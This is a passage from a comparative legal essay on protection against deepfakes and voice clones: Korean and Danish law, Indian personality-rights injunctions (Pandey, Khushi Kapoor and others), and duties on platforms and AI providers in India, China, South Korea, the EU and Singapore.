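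Even a professional performer may have trouble. The Court Library of Korea's *각급법원(제1,2심) 판결공보* (2026) reports a dispute that came before the Seoul Central District Court in 2025. A singer known for animation and advertising themes had recorded material for a company that makes singing-synthesis software. The company later paid the singer 10 million won (about US$7,000) to record 50 pop songs for an upgraded version, but used the recordings to create a voice for a different program. The singer sought an order to stop the production and sale of that program, and had to argue that Koreans widely recognised the voice. In China, the singer could have argued, as the voice actor Yin did successfully, that permission to use recordings does not include permission to build a new synthetic voice.

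Koreans who are not famous can rely on general tort law, which protects the voice as part of the personality. Shin & Kim's *대법원 2025. 10. 16. 선고 2025다204730 판결* describes an employment dispute in which the Supreme Court applied that protection in October 2025. A manager had twice secretly recorded conversations with an employee about the closure of their office, and the employer used the recordings as evidence. The court held that recording or distributing a voice without consent can infringe the speaker's rights, but that secret recording is not automatically unlawful. Judges must consider whether the recorder used deception or threats, whether anyone distributed the recording, what purpose it served and how much harm it did. The employee lost on this point. Each of these factors would weigh more heavily against someone who publishes a voice clone to deceive people, but the case concerned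 real speech, so it does not settle how judges would treat synthetic speech.

The Korean Ministry of Justice has proposed a broader right. According to the law firm Hwawoo's newsletter *메타버스와 퍼블리시티권의 제문제* (2023), the ministry invited comments between December 2022 and February 2023 on a Civil Act amendment that would give everyone, famous or not, a right to the commercial use of their name, likeness and voice. The right still appears to be only a proposal, as Mendis and colleagues described it in December 2025. When the Korean Ministry of Justice (2026) asked the National Assembly in July to pass 20 priority bills, the Civil Act change it highlighted was instead a declaration that animals are not things. Even if the legislature adopts the proposal, it will concern commercial use, so a private person whose enemy clones her voice to humiliate her would still depend on tort and criminal law.

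### Denmark's unfinished amendment

The Danish bill would forbid anyone to make available to the public realistic, digitally generated imitations of a person's appearance or voice without that person's consent. The protection would extend to everyone, including foreign nationals, and the victim would not have to be famous or show that the maker earned money. A separate provision would protect performers against realistic imitations of their performances, but Teilmann-Lock (2025) notes in *Copyright extension* that it would cover only citizens and residents of the European Economic Area.

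The bill is narrower than China's Civil Code in two ways. It covers only the sharing of deepfakes, so one that stays on its maker's computer would be lawful. It also covers only realistic imitations, so the anime figure that Cheng's fellow group member made of her in the Beijing case would probably fall outside it. The bill has an exception for satire, parody and social criticism.

The amendment was not in force at the start of December 2026, although some older publications give earlier starting dates. The government announced a broad political agreement in June 2025 and consulted on a draft that summer. The draft published by the Danish parliament had a starting date of 31 March 2026, and a later version, which Denmark notified to the European Commission, moved it to 1 July. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) repeated the July date in January, and IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's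 proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026) still described a draft on 1 June. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced the bill in parliament on 8 October. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports that she hopes it will take effect at the New Year, and The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026) notes that it still needed parliament's approval.

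Somebody turned a picture from Stampe's own profile into a video in which she appeared to speak, and she told reporters that a satire label at the end did not make it less intrusive. She also mentioned Karsten Hønge, a politician whose likeness appeared in hundreds of fake posts about Greenland. The main aim is to make platforms remove such material quickly. Victims would report it as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act, and regulators could fine platforms that ignore their obligations. The Danish Ministry of Culture acknowledges that the removal would apply only in Denmark, so people in other countries might still see the fake.

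### The objection that a face is not a creative work

Copyright normally rewards people for making something. In *Of copyright, Denmark and deepfakes* (de Leon, 2025), David Haskell, a lawyer in Phnom Penh, says he cannot see how a face or voice is an original work of authorship. Divina Ilas-Panganiban, a lawyer in Manila, says copyright in a human face would have to belong to the "divine creator". Both think the right fits better in privacy or similar laws. Japanese copyright law has the same difficulty because it protects creative expressions of thoughts or feelings. 福岡 and 佐々木 (2025) conclude in *生成AIによる肖像と声の無許諾利用への法的対応* that a natural speaking or singing voice can hardly meet that definition.

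The copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz also objects that copyright law exists largely to help people share and sell creative material through licences, whereas the Danish bill is meant to stop material from spreading. A member of the Folketinget (2025) put this objection to the minister in a written question.

The reply to the first objection is fairly convincing. The bill adds separate protections rather than classifying a face as a work, and the statute it amends already contains more than authors' rights. European copyright laws have long protected record companies and broadcasters that create nothing original themselves. Supporters also see practical benefits. Akshata Kamath, a lawyer in Bengaluru, told de Leon that the bill would give foreigners clear rights in Denmark and a way to enforce them. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, it would give people a legal basis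 for using the removal procedures in the Digital Services Act.

But those procedures cover anything that is illegal under EU or national law, so Denmark could trigger them just as well by putting the right in a civil or privacy statute. Copyright adds a stricter EU regime that can make platforms directly liable for infringing copies their users upload. The European Commission questioned Denmark's extension of that regime in February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission issued opinion on Danish Bill amending Copyright Act*. It also had doubts about how the performers' right fits with EU copyright rules and how long it would last after death. A right outside copyright law would have avoided much of this trouble, but without the stricter liability for platforms.

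### Property or dignity

Lawyers disagree about whether control over one's likeness is a kind of property or a part of human dignity. *韓国のパブリシティ権立法への批判* (Nam Hyung-doo, 2025), a critique of South Korea's publicity rights legislation, cites the comparative lawyer James Whitman's argument that Europeans approach privacy through dignity and Americans through liberty, and so protect different things. The question matters in practice because people can sell property and leave it to heirs, but they cannot sell their dignity.

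Japan's panel did not agree on whether the publicity right can be transferred. Some members thought it cannot, because it comes from the personality, while others would allow transfers to some extent because it protects financial interests. If an actor signed a contract transferring the right to a talent agency, judges taking the first view would treat the contract as an exclusive licence. The agency might then win damages from an infringer who ignored its warnings, but it could obtain an injunction only in exceptional cases. On the second view, the agency could own the right and enforce it directly. That would help actors who cannot afford to sue, but it would also let an agency decide what an actor's cloned voice is used to say after the actor has left.

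The law can protect likeness on more than one basis. The Japanese panel would let an actress recover for both the damage to her commercial image and her distress when somebody publishes a sexual deepfake of her. A sensible arrangement would let people license their likeness for particular uses while keeping a right to object that no contract can remove.

### Copies of the dead

The same disagreement affects whether the right survives the person's death. Property passes to heirs, while a right based purely on personality ends unless legislators provide otherwise. The rules already in force vary widely.

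| Country | Who can act after the death | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| China | Spouse, children and parents; other close relatives if there are none | No fixed term |
| Japan | Relatives, for injury to their own feelings; whether heirs can also use the publicity right is disputed | No fixed term, but the claim weakens with time |
| India (Delhi High Court, 2023) | Nobody, for the dead person's own rights | The rights end at death |
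| Germany | Spouse or partner and children; parents if there are none | 10 years for pictures |
| Spain | The person named in a will, or close relatives; a public prosecutor if there are none | 80 years for the prosecutor or an organisation named in the will |

The Indian decision concerned the film actor Sushant Singh Rajput, who died in 2020. His father sued to stop a film based on the actor's life and death. The Delhi High Court refused an interim injunction, holding that the actor's privacy, publicity and personality rights had ended with his death and could not pass to his father. The ruling came before trial and concerned a dramatisation rather than a deepfake, but its reasoning would also prevent a family from relying on those rights against an AI copy.

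Mendis and colleagues describe the lack of protection after death as one of the main loopholes in Japanese law, because relatives cannot use the dead person's personality rights. The panel agreed that the general right ends at death, but noted that relatives can sue over the injury to their own love and respect for the dead person, which narrows the gap. A judge would ask whether the copy would have been unlawful if the person were alive, then consider how long ago the death was and how close the relatives were. The panel thought that a sexual deepfake of a dead actor would very probably be unlawful under this test. It is much less certain that an AI film that simply gives the actor a new role would be, and a person with no surviving family has nobody to bring the claim.

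Denmark's bill would end protection 50 years after death. Fixed terms are easier to apply, but their length matters a great deal for historical and political figures. De Leon mentions a manipulated video that circulated before Indonesia's 2024 elections, in which former president Suharto appeared to endorse candidates. Suharto died in 2008, so Germany's 10-year term would already have expired, while Denmark's 50-year term would have lasted until 2058.

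## India's court orders against unnamed impersonators

Kolay (2024) points out in *Lights, Camera and Action* that no Indian statute names a right in one's face or voice, and that the Supreme Court has never ruled on the right itself. India's High Courts, the senior courts in its states and in Delhi, have built one out of older legal claims. They have done so mostly through interim injunctions that celebrities obtain against people who have not yet been identified.

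There is a good case for leaving these cases to judges, because a judge can hear a victim within days of an upload, while Parliament could take years to pass a law. The person who made the copy is usually anonymous, but an Indian court can order the platform to stop showing it and, at the same time, order that the poster be identified. Platforms also have a reason to wait for a judge. In Shreya Singhal v. Union of India (2015), the Supreme Court held that an intermediary keeps its safe harbour until a court or the government tells it to remove something, because companies should not have to judge every complaint themselves. The government's 2026 rules on AI content add separate duties.

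Some of the complaints are strong under almost any reading of the law. In 2026 a man asked the Delhi High Court to act against a film that used an AI avatar of him as the lead and put him in fabricated romantic scenes. Raj Shamani, a popular podcast host, complained about Telegram channels that posed as him and persuaded followers to share personal data. Shamani did not know whom to sue, so he could hardly have started an ordinary lawsuit.

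A judge who hears only the claimant and works from a list that the claimant's lawyers wrote may order the removal of lawful material. How often that happens depends on what the judge makes the claimant prove and how closely anyone checks the list.

### From dolls to deepfakes

The Indian right comes partly from privacy law. In Rajagopal v. State of Tamil Nadu (1994), which concerned a magazine's plan to print a condemned prisoner's life story, the Supreme Court remarked that using a person's name or likeness without consent could violate their privacy. Other cases were based on passing off. In D.M. Entertainment v. Baby Gift House (2010), the singer Daler Mehndi's company sued shops that sold dolls resembling him. The Delhi High Court held that people may decide whether others use their likeness commercially.

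Two years later, in a dispute over jewellery advertising, the same court gave the publicity right its usual commercial meaning. SCC Online, a legal database, cites that case alongside a 2015 Madras High Court ruling on the film star Rajinikanth's objection to a film that used his persona. The Madras judges held that a celebrity need not prove that anyone was confused, which removed the element of misrepresentation that passing off requires.

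In November 2022, Justice Navin Chawla of the Delhi High Court restrained the public at large from infringing the rights of the actor Amitabh Bachchan, according to Film Information's *Landmark Judgement* (2022). The actor Anil Kapoor won a similar order in Anil Kapoor v. Simply Life India (2023). It covered his voice and film dialogue as well as his picture, and extended to GIFs (short looping clips) and AI-made material. Judges in later cases have relied heavily on the Kapoor order.

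In her August 2026 order for the actress Khushi Kapoor, Justice Jyoti Singh called it well settled that a person with such rights deserves an injunction. She cited the D.M. Entertainment case, Anil Kapoor's order and a 2024 order for the actor Jackie Shroff. The last two were interim orders that judges made *ex parte*, without opposing argument. The principle may still be sound, but "well settled" overstates how firmly it is established.

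Claims multiplied in 2025. The actress Aishwarya Rai Bachchan obtained an order from the Delhi High Court (2025) in September. The Week's *Delhi HC protects actor-MP Jaya Bachchan's personality rights* (2025) reports that five members of her family had gone to the same court by November. Telangana Today (2026) lists a spiritual leader, a journalist and the deputy chief minister of Andhra Pradesh among those granted interim relief. Several cricketers sued in 2026, including Gautam Gambhir in March and Yuvraj Singh in July.

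Nearly all these claimants are famous, and the doctrine favours them. In the director Karan Johar's case, the judge held that celebrity status "inherently grants" a person proprietary rights over their personality. That rule would have done little for Cheng, the member of the Chinese photography group. A private person in India could rely on privacy instead, and Kolay argues that judges choose between privacy and property to suit the facts. But the lawyers who bring these suits usually start with awards, endorsements and follower counts. Shamani's judge also treated the misuse itself as evidence, since a name that businesses use to sell things probably has commercial value. Japan's panel made a similar inference about drawing power.

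Indian courts require little proof from a claimant who is famous enough. *What's in a name?*, a post on the Indian legal blog SpicyIP, compares rulings from Delhi, Madras and Bombay and objects that judges treat the use of a celebrity's name or picture as enough to prove a false endorsement. That approach makes the Indian test similar to China's recognisability test, but without the written exceptions in China's Civil Code.

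### How a suit proceeds

A claimant files a commercial suit against the unknown uploaders, named as John Doe or Ashok Kumar; any businesses that the claimant can identify; and the platforms, which are included mainly to carry out orders. Claimants often add the ministries responsible for information technology and telecommunications, which can instruct internet providers. Commercial claimants normally have to try mediation first, but the judge waives this because the matter is urgent.

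The judge then applies the usual three-part test for an interim injunction. The claimant must show a *prima facie* case, meaning one that looks sound on the papers. The balance of convenience must favour the claimant, meaning that an order would do less harm than refusing one. The claimant must also face irreparable harm, which money paid after a trial would not put right.

In practice the first part, the *prima facie* case, matters most. The Delhi High Court's *Karan Johar versus Ashok Kumar/John Doe & Ors* (2025) deals with the other two parts in a few sentences. In the same court's *Raj Shamani & Anr. versus John Doe/Ashok Kumar & Ors* (2025), the same judge, Justice Manmeet Pritam Singh Arora, went straight from the *prima facie* case to the remedy.

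Shamani's lawyers sorted their list of web addresses (URLs) into six groups: AI-generated or morphed content, websites that sold bookings with him, fake endorsements, chatbots, copied podcast clips, and obscene material. Justice Arora gave the platforms 72 hours to remove the listed items.

She also ordered the platforms to disclose basic subscriber information, meaning the details they hold about an account's owner. The claimant uses these details to replace "John Doe" with real names, and the uploaders receive a summons and a chance to defend themselves only after that. The disclosure may be the most valuable part of the order for a fraud victim, since a removed advertisement can reappear under another account. In the invented case of the singer and the investment app, it could lead the singer to the person who paid for the advertisement.

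The same power is worrying when the uploader has done nothing wrong. Justice Arora declined to order the removal of several videos presented as parody, and suggested that Shamani bring a separate suit over them. Yet she told Google to hand over the details of three of the uploaders. They had to be identified before anyone could serve papers on them, but they lost their anonymity before a court had found anything against them. She was more careful with a group of users on two other platforms, asking for their details but saying she wanted to hear from them before making any order about their posts.

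The last step deals with copies that appear later. Shamani could send mirror or identical content to the platforms without returning to court, and they had 48 hours to remove it or explain their reservations. The explanation matters because the fans who make GIFs, for example, seldom have a lawyer in court, so a company's lawyer may be the only person there with a reason to question the list. In Johar's case, Google's lawyer pointed out that Johar already had a contract with Tenor, Google's GIF site, so he might have authorised some of the clips he was complaining about. Justice Arora therefore made him identify particular clips, which Google could check against the contract.

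### Alakh Pandey's stickers

Alakh Pandey, founder of the Indian education company Physics Wallah, obtained an order from the Delhi High Court on 5 August 2026 in *Alakh Pandey versus John Doe(s) and Ors* (2026). *Delhi HC* (Bhatt, 2026) describes the order as a warning against using personality rights to suppress caricature. The order is the most careful of the recent ones, but it still has serious gaps.

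Pandey's lawyers first asked the court, in prayers (a) and (b), to stop the defendants from hosting, indexing, adapting, downloading or otherwise using any aspect of his persona in a way that violated his rights or tarnished his reputation. They also asked for the suspension of accounts, domain names and payment codes, and for orders that would have covered infringers he had not yet found.

Justice Anup Jairam Bhambhani thought the concept of personality rights Pandey relied on might be "over broad and therefore susceptible to misapplication". He did not want anyone to use it to hide information about wrongdoing or suppress caricature and parody. He therefore protected Pandey only against material that portrayed him in a sexually vulgar way, made money from his personality without a licence, or impersonated him.

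The day after an earlier hearing, Pandey's lawyers submitted a table that sorted the addresses into the same three groups. The commercial group consists mainly of sites offering discount codes for his company's courses, along with the sites' social media pages. The impersonation group has three entries, on Telegram, LinkedIn and X. The group headed "Vulgar, obscene or sexually explicit" is by far the largest, with 43 entries.

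Of those 43, 32 are stickers, small pictures that people send in chat messages, and eight are GIFs on Tenor. Only three are posts on Instagram or YouTube. The stickers have meaningless file names, but the GIFs have descriptive ones. One includes the Hindi for "study", another mentions Women's Day, and a third is just Pandey's name and his company's. Others are cruder. One contains an abbreviated insult aimed at somebody who will not study, and a couple may be sexual jokes.

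Justice Bhambhani did not describe any of the items, so readers of the order cannot tell why a clip about studying counts as sexually vulgar. He may have looked at every one, and file names do not prove what a picture shows. The heading on the lawyers' table is also wider than the category he approved. A rude meme could be "vulgar" without being sexual, and his own warning about caricature suggests that such a meme should have stayed up. He wrote only that the URLs appeared, at first sight, to fall within the three groups. That is probably enough for the discount sites and fake accounts, because their addresses reveal most of the problem, but he could have described each of the 40 stickers and GIFs in a sentence without much extra work.

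The injunction is also hard to interpret. Justice Bhambhani limited protection to three kinds of violation, then granted the injunction "in terms of prayer (a) and (b)", the broad requests with which Pandey's lawyers had begun. A court would probably read those words in light of his limits. But a sticker maker who wants to know whether a harmless cartoon of Pandey is still allowed has to reconcile the two passages, and disobeying an injunction can lead to prison. The order would have avoided this difficulty if it had repeated only the three categories.

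The order is narrower in one respect than its wording suggests. It restrains 12 named defendants but not the John Does listed first, so it does not bind everyone online. The platforms must also give Pandey the 12 defendants' identities, addresses and payment details.

### The check on mirror sites

Blocked websites often return at a slightly different address. Justice Bhambhani let Pandey deal with these without asking for a fresh injunction each time, as follows:

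1. Pandey sends the internet provider or domain registrar a sworn statement, with evidence that a new site is a mirror of a blocked one.
2. The provider checks whether that is technically true.
3. If it is, the provider blocks the site for the time being.
4. Pandey applies at the same time to add the site to the lawsuit, where the judge can consider it.

The court may penalize a false or bad-faith statement. The design is consistent with the Shreya Singhal ruling because the provider decides only whether two sites match, not whether the content is lawful.

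This works well for something like a copied coupon site but poorly for most of Pandey's list, since somebody who re-uploads a sticker to another service has not created a mirror website. The passage also refers to mirror sites that infringe Pandey's "copyright", although the injunction rests on personality rights. That wording would suit a film studio chasing pirate sites. Justice Bhambhani saw little risk of abuse because a claimant would be unlikely to block a site he had licensed. That holds for pirated films, but in a personality case the more likely abuse is an attempt to block a critic, who would not have a licence anyway.

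### Khushi Kapoor's 170 addresses

A week later, on 12 August, Justice Singh made a very different order in the same court in Khushi Kapoor's case. Kapoor made her debut in a Netflix film in 2023 and has two million Instagram followers. Her complaints included pornographic fakes, chatbots that imitated her, an AI image site with a search page for her name, and a Facebook page that she did not run but that used her name and had about 567,000 followers.

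Her lawyers limited their immediate request to part of a longer list. Delhi High Court's *Khushi Kapoor versus Ashok Kumar/John Doe & Ors* (2026) has an annexe with 170 URLs:

- 91 photographs on a stock picture site
- 61 posters on a single sales site
- 10 pages and images on a site for nude pictures
- 6 pages on the AI image site
- 2 pages on the chatbot site

Only the last eight appear under headings that mention AI. The ten nude images may be AI-made as well, since Kapoor's suit complained of such fakes, but the annexe does not label them that way. Posters and stock photographs make up almost nine-tenths of the list. Their captions describe an actress at film premieres, at fashion shows and outside cafés in Mumbai, which suggests photographers took them during routine celebrity coverage.

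Selling posters of an actress without paying her is a familiar kind of publicity-right violation. The claim over the stock photographs is more doubtful. The site belongs to Living Media, the company behind the magazine *India Today*, and it licenses pictures for publications as well as advertisements. A newspaper reporting on a premiere normally wouldn't need Kapoor's permission to print such a picture, though an advertiser would need it to put one on a shampoo bottle. Justice Singh found that offering the pictures for licence exploited Kapoor's likeness and violated copyright, but the copyright in a press photograph usually belongs to the photographer or the agency. No lawyer appeared for Living Media to make either point.

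The restraint is also broad, barring the unknown defendants and four others from using Kapoor's name, image or any other attribute without her consent "for any commercial and/or personal gains and/or otherwise". The words "and/or otherwise" remove most of the restriction to uses for gain. Justice Singh did not mention caricature or reporting, and did not sort the forbidden uses into categories.

Living Media had 36 hours to remove its photographs, and the two ministries had 36 hours to tell internet providers to act on the rest of the list. That is a sensible route for the AI sites, whose operators are companies in Hong Kong and the United States, although Indian providers can only block access from India. The order has no procedure for identifying uploaders or dealing with later copies.

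| Order | Material listed | Time to remove it | Uploaders' details | Later copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karan Johar, September 2025 | Merchandise, GIFs, fake accounts, insulting posts | Mostly one week | Platforms must disclose | Johar may ask platforms to remove them |
| Raj Shamani, November 2025 | Six categories | 72 hours | Platforms must disclose | Platforms remove or object within 48 hours |
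| Alakh Pandey, August 2026 | Three categories | No hours stated | Platforms must disclose, including payment details | Provider checks and blocks mirror sites |
| Khushi Kapoor, August 2026 | 170 URLs, mostly photographs and posters | 36 hours | No order | No procedure |

The difference partly reflects the judges' temperaments. Both cited the D.M. Entertainment case, Justice Bhambhani for its warning about free speech and Justice Singh for the right itself. Yuvraj Singh's case that summer also supported the strict approach. The court said that violators needed "a heavy hand" and gave two merchandise sellers a 24-hour deadline, according to SCC Online's *From Fake Quotes to Fake Merchandise* (2026).

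The court was probably right to act quickly against the fake nude images and chatbots of Kapoor, which could do her lasting harm every day they stayed up. The photographs from 2019 seem much less urgent. If judges dealt with fakes on the first day and gave a picture library two weeks to reply, the claimant would lose very little.

### Separate wrongs, separate proof

Justice Singh had herself expressed doubts a month earlier, in a suit the cricketer Abhishek Sharma brought over material that included an AI-altered picture of him with his manager. According to *Delhi HC on Abhishek Sharma's Personality Rights Suit* (2026), she remarked that there was a "thin line between defamation and personality rights" and that the law was in flux. Meta's lawyer argued that if the right covered all adverse content, companies would have to clean up the internet. *Delhi High Court issues summons in Abhishek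 Sharma's personality rights suit* (Srivastava, 2026) reports that on 9 July she ordered the removal of offending content but refused an injunction against newly added defendants until they had received a summons.

A claimant who can call an insult a misuse of personality avoids the stricter test that defamation claimants face before trial. In Bloomberg v. Zee (2024), the Supreme Court warned judges against stopping publication before trial except in exceptional cases. In the D.M. Entertainment case, the Delhi court had likewise said that a celebrity who felt defamed by a caricature could seek damages for libel. But Justice Arora ordered platforms to remove "disparaging" posts about Johar to protect his personality rights, although part of Johar's complaint was that the posts were abusive.

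Kumar (2026), in *[Part I] The Road Not Taken (Down)*, describes India's personality right as a collection of distinct claims, and sees the orders of August 2026 as the first sign that judges are separating them. Hindustan Times' *From Amitabh Bachchan to Janhvi Kapoor* (2026) also describes a narrower approach. Thapliyal (2026), in *Broad 'Personality Rights' Claims Risk Free Speech*, reports that in October a lawyer assisting the court in the suit of Khushi's sister Janhvi argued that Indian law has no standalone personality claim that comes with a broad John Doe injunction.

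Justice Purushaindra Kumar Kaurav adopted much of this view in November, holding that personality rights are not a single cause of action and that merely using someone's identity is not unlawful (Thapliyal, 2026, *Personality Rights Not A Single Cause Of Action*). That holding is hard to reconcile with the 2015 Madras ruling, under which any unlawful use of a celebrity's persona was actionable even without confusion, and with the blanket wording of Khushi Kapoor's order.

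He applied the same reasoning to Sharma's suit on 23 November, in Delhi High Court's *Abhishek Sharma vs Ashok Kumar & Ors* (2026). Akila News (2026), a Gujarati-language news site, reports that he counted five kinds of grievance in the suit, concerning reputation, privacy, dignity, commercial value and publicity. He refused to treat them as a single broad right that could support a single broad injunction.

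Separating the claims need not leave victims worse off. Khushi Kapoor could still get a fake nude picture removed quickly on grounds of privacy and dignity, and a T-shirt seller would still have to answer a publicity or passing-off claim. Claimants whose real complaint is an insult would lose out, because the maker could then rely on the defences to defamation. Separation also means more work for claimants' lawyers, but Pandey's lawyers did much of it overnight.

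Justice Kaurav's approach has not yet settled the law. Judges of equal rank have made contrary orders, and an appeal court would have to choose between the two approaches. Khushi Kapoor's case returns to court on 18 December 2026.

### Final judgments

Few of the recent suits seem to have reached a final judgment, though no published count appears to exist. The clearest example of one that has is Amitabh Bachchan's. On 6 November 2026, almost four years after his first interim order, Justice Kaurav granted a final decree that restrains several defendants from unauthorised commercial use of Bachchan's name, image and voice, according to *Delhi High Court Decrees Amitabh Bachchan's Personality Rights Suit Against Multiple Defendants* (Thapliyal, 2026). Anil Kapoor's suit, which later judges often cite, was still at the written pleadings stage when the Delhi High Court dealt with it in 2024.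 Sharma's November ruling concerned, among other things, whether to confirm his interim order, so a trial is probably still to come.

The delay arises because claimants have most of what they wanted once the platforms remove the listed material, and somebody who made a sticker is unlikely to hire a lawyer in Delhi to get it back. The interim order therefore decides the matter in practice. Judges could reduce the risk of error by recording a reason for removing each item, or each group of identical items, before ordering its removal, and by setting an early date on which the order lapses unless the claimant returns to justify it. Shamani's and Johar's cases were each due back in court after five months, which is a long time for a lawful video to be unavailable.

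## The case for duties on platforms and AI providers

The case for putting duties on companies starts with people who can't afford the kind of commercial lawsuit that produced the Delhi orders. A schoolteacher whose face appears in an investment advertisement probably has no lawyer, does not know who made the clip, and may hear about it only after strangers have lost money. The company whose software made the clip, or the one that showed it to viewers, could have acted sooner.

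Suing is hard even when the victim finds somebody to sue. Peng and Lee point out that an American claimant may struggle to show that one uploader's post caused her distress when many other accounts shared the same clip. They describe Chinese law as shifting responsibility for prevention from individuals to platforms.

The case for duties is strongest for advertisements. A platform takes the advertiser's money, chooses the audience, and can demand identification and check the advertisement before anyone sees it. It also holds payment records that the victim would need a court order to see. A platform knows much less about ordinary posts, since it cannot tell from a clip whether the person shown agreed to it. Governments have therefore chosen duties that companies can carry out without knowing this, such as reminding users about consent, labelling synthetic media, verifying advertisers' identities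 and removing material after a complaint.

### India's rules on synthetic content

India added its duties to the Information Technology Rules, which set conditions for an intermediary's safe harbour. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published the *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026) in the official gazette on 10 February, and they took effect on 20 February. The ministry's *Corrigenda* (2026), published six days later, corrected two references to criminal statutes and left the duties unchanged.

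The amendment covers "synthetically generated information", meaning audio or visual material that is created or altered by computer to appear real and that shows a person or event in a way viewers are likely to take as genuine. The person need not exist, so the definition includes more than deepfakes. It excludes text and obvious cartoons, and would probably not cover the anime figure in Cheng's case.

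Ordinary editing, such as colour correction, does not count if it leaves the meaning unchanged. Documents, presentations and teaching materials are also exempt unless the result is a false record. Translation is exempt if it does not alter any material part of the original. A film clip dubbed into Tamil with a clone of the actor's voice would probably still count, because the new speech is a material part of the recording. The exclusions do not mention satire.

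A company that offers a tool for making or sharing synthetic material must take reasonable technical measures to stop users from breaking the law with it. The rules specifically list sexual and intimate material, false documents, material about obtaining weapons or explosives, and material that misrepresents a real person's identity, voice, conduct or words in a way likely to deceive. All other synthetic material needs a prominent label, or a spoken notice at the start of an audio clip. As far as technically feasible, it also needs permanent metadata (information stored inside the file) that identifies the company's system.

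The wording on impersonation is ambiguous. The rule forbids synthetic material that violates any law, then adds that this "includes any such" material in the listed groups. If "such" means material that is already illegal, the reference to deceptive portrayals is only an example. If it means synthetic material in general, a tool must block every deceptive deepfake, even one that no other law forbids. A clearly labelled parody would probably be safe on either reading, since viewers who see the label are unlikely to be deceived.

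Before publishing a post, the largest social networks must also ask the user to declare whether it is synthetic, check the answer with technical tools, and label the post if it is. A network that knowingly permits or promotes material that breaks the rules, or fails to act on it, has failed in its due diligence and risks losing its safe harbour.

The amendment also shortened the deadlines for responding to complaints and orders.

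| What starts the clock | Old deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A court order or official notice that material is unlawful | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A person's complaint about intimate images or impersonation | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Other urgent complaints | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| General complaints | 15 days | 7 days |

The two-hour deadline matters most to ordinary victims because they can trigger it themselves. In the invented case of the singer and the investment app, the singer could report the advertisement as an impersonation without a lawyer and expect a response the same day. The three-hour deadline requires a judge or an authorised official to act, and a police officer who sends the notice must be at least a Deputy Inspector General.

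Platforms must also warn users that if they break the synthetic-media rules, their identity may be disclosed to the victim "in accordance with applicable law". Such disclosure could spare a victim the lawsuit that Raj Shamani needed to obtain these details. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, objects in *India's Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026) that the rules do not require a platform to notify the user first or let them contest the claim. It wants a judge to authorise every disclosure. But the order in Shamani's case showed that a judge's approval does not help a user who has had no chance to reply.

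### China's consent prompts, labels and digital humans

China's Deep Synthesis Provisions of 2023 regulate AI tools that generate or alter media, which regulators call by the neutral term "deep synthesis". According to DLA Piper, a service that can alter faces or voices must remind its users to get informed, express consent from anyone whose face or voice they alter. Providers must also verify their users' identities and give people a convenient way to complain.

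Users can easily click past a reminder, but one who has seen it can hardly claim later to have thought consent was unnecessary. The identity check gives a claimant or the police someone to look for. The reminder also supports other duties. Peng and Lee note that China's personal information law treats faces and voiceprints as sensitive data, which a company may process only with separate consent.

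China's rule on visible and hidden labels took effect in September 2025. It covers text, pictures, video, sound and virtual scenes. The hidden label is supposed to survive downloading and sharing, and providers must require distributors by contract to preserve the labels. The rule also prohibits anyone from removing a mandatory label.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, published draft measures on "digital virtual humans" on 3 April 2026 and took comments until 6 May. According to Digital Watch's *China closes consultation on digital virtual human services* (2026), the draft defines them as virtual figures that simulate a human appearance and may have a voice, behaviour, a personality or the ability to interact. This would presumably cover the AI companion in He's case and a synthetic presenter that sells goods on a livestream.

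The draft would require separate consent before a company used sensitive personal information to model such a figure, and a parent's or guardian's consent for a child under 14. If the person withdrew consent, the company would have to delete the information and keep no copy in any form. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China closes consultation on draft Administrative Measures* (2026) adds that withdrawal would also end the virtual human "unless otherwise agreed". That exception could greatly affect actors, because a studio could write such an agreement into its standard contract.

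The draft would make brands, agencies and platforms responsible, according to Mondaq (2026), which expects the label to stay visible for as long as the virtual human is in use. The draft also bans false promotion by virtual humans, which Chinese law already forbids. The proposed fines stop at 200,000 yuan (about US$28,000), a small sum for a large advertiser, although other laws may allow heavier penalties. The measures do not appear to be final, since Digital Policy Alert's timeline ends with the close of the consultation.

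### Labels in South Korea and the European Union

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Businesses that provide generative AI must tell users about it, mark its output, and give a clear notice when synthetic sound, images or video are hard to distinguish from reality. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about US$20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. These duties fall on the business that provides the AI, so a person who uses an app to make a deepfake does not have to label it.

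The EU's disclosure rule applies to professional users instead, and DLA Piper notes that it exempts personal, non-professional use. An amendment that took effect in July postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI and kept the disclosure rule's start date of 2 August 2026. But it gave providers of generators already on the market a few extra months to add machine-readable marks.

| Place | Who must label | What needs a label | Satire and art |
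|---|---|---|---|
| India | AI tools and the largest social networks | Realistic synthetic audio and visual material | No special rule |
| China | AI services and distributing platforms | Synthetic text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes | No special rule |
| South Korea | Businesses that provide AI | Generative AI output, with a clear notice if it is realistic | The notice may take a form that does not spoil the work |
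| European Union | Professional users; AI providers add hidden marks | Deepfakes, and some text on matters of public interest | Disclosure must not hamper display or enjoyment |

The Korean and European rules handle satire better than India's. A comedian can put the notice in the credits of a sketch instead of across a politician's face, and viewers can still find out that the footage is fake. India could add the same rule without weakening its protection against fraud.

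### Impersonation scams in Singapore and Taiwan

Labelling rules depend on the cooperation of the maker or the tool, and a swindler has no reason to cooperate. Peng and Lee mention a finance employee who transferred $25 million after a deepfake video call, and fabrications in Singapore involving former prime minister Lee Hsien Loong and former president Halimah Yacob. Labelling rules are unlikely to stop a live call like that, because there is no post to mark or remove. Advertisements offer more opportunities to intervene, and Singapore and Taiwan have concentrated on the companies that sell the advertising space.

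In September 2025 the Singapore police ordered Meta to act against Facebook advertisements, accounts and pages that impersonated senior government office-holders. It was the first order of its kind under the Online Criminal Harms Act. Meta had until the end of the month to introduce measures including stronger facial recognition and faster review of reports from users in Singapore, or face a fine of up to S$1 million (about US$780,000).

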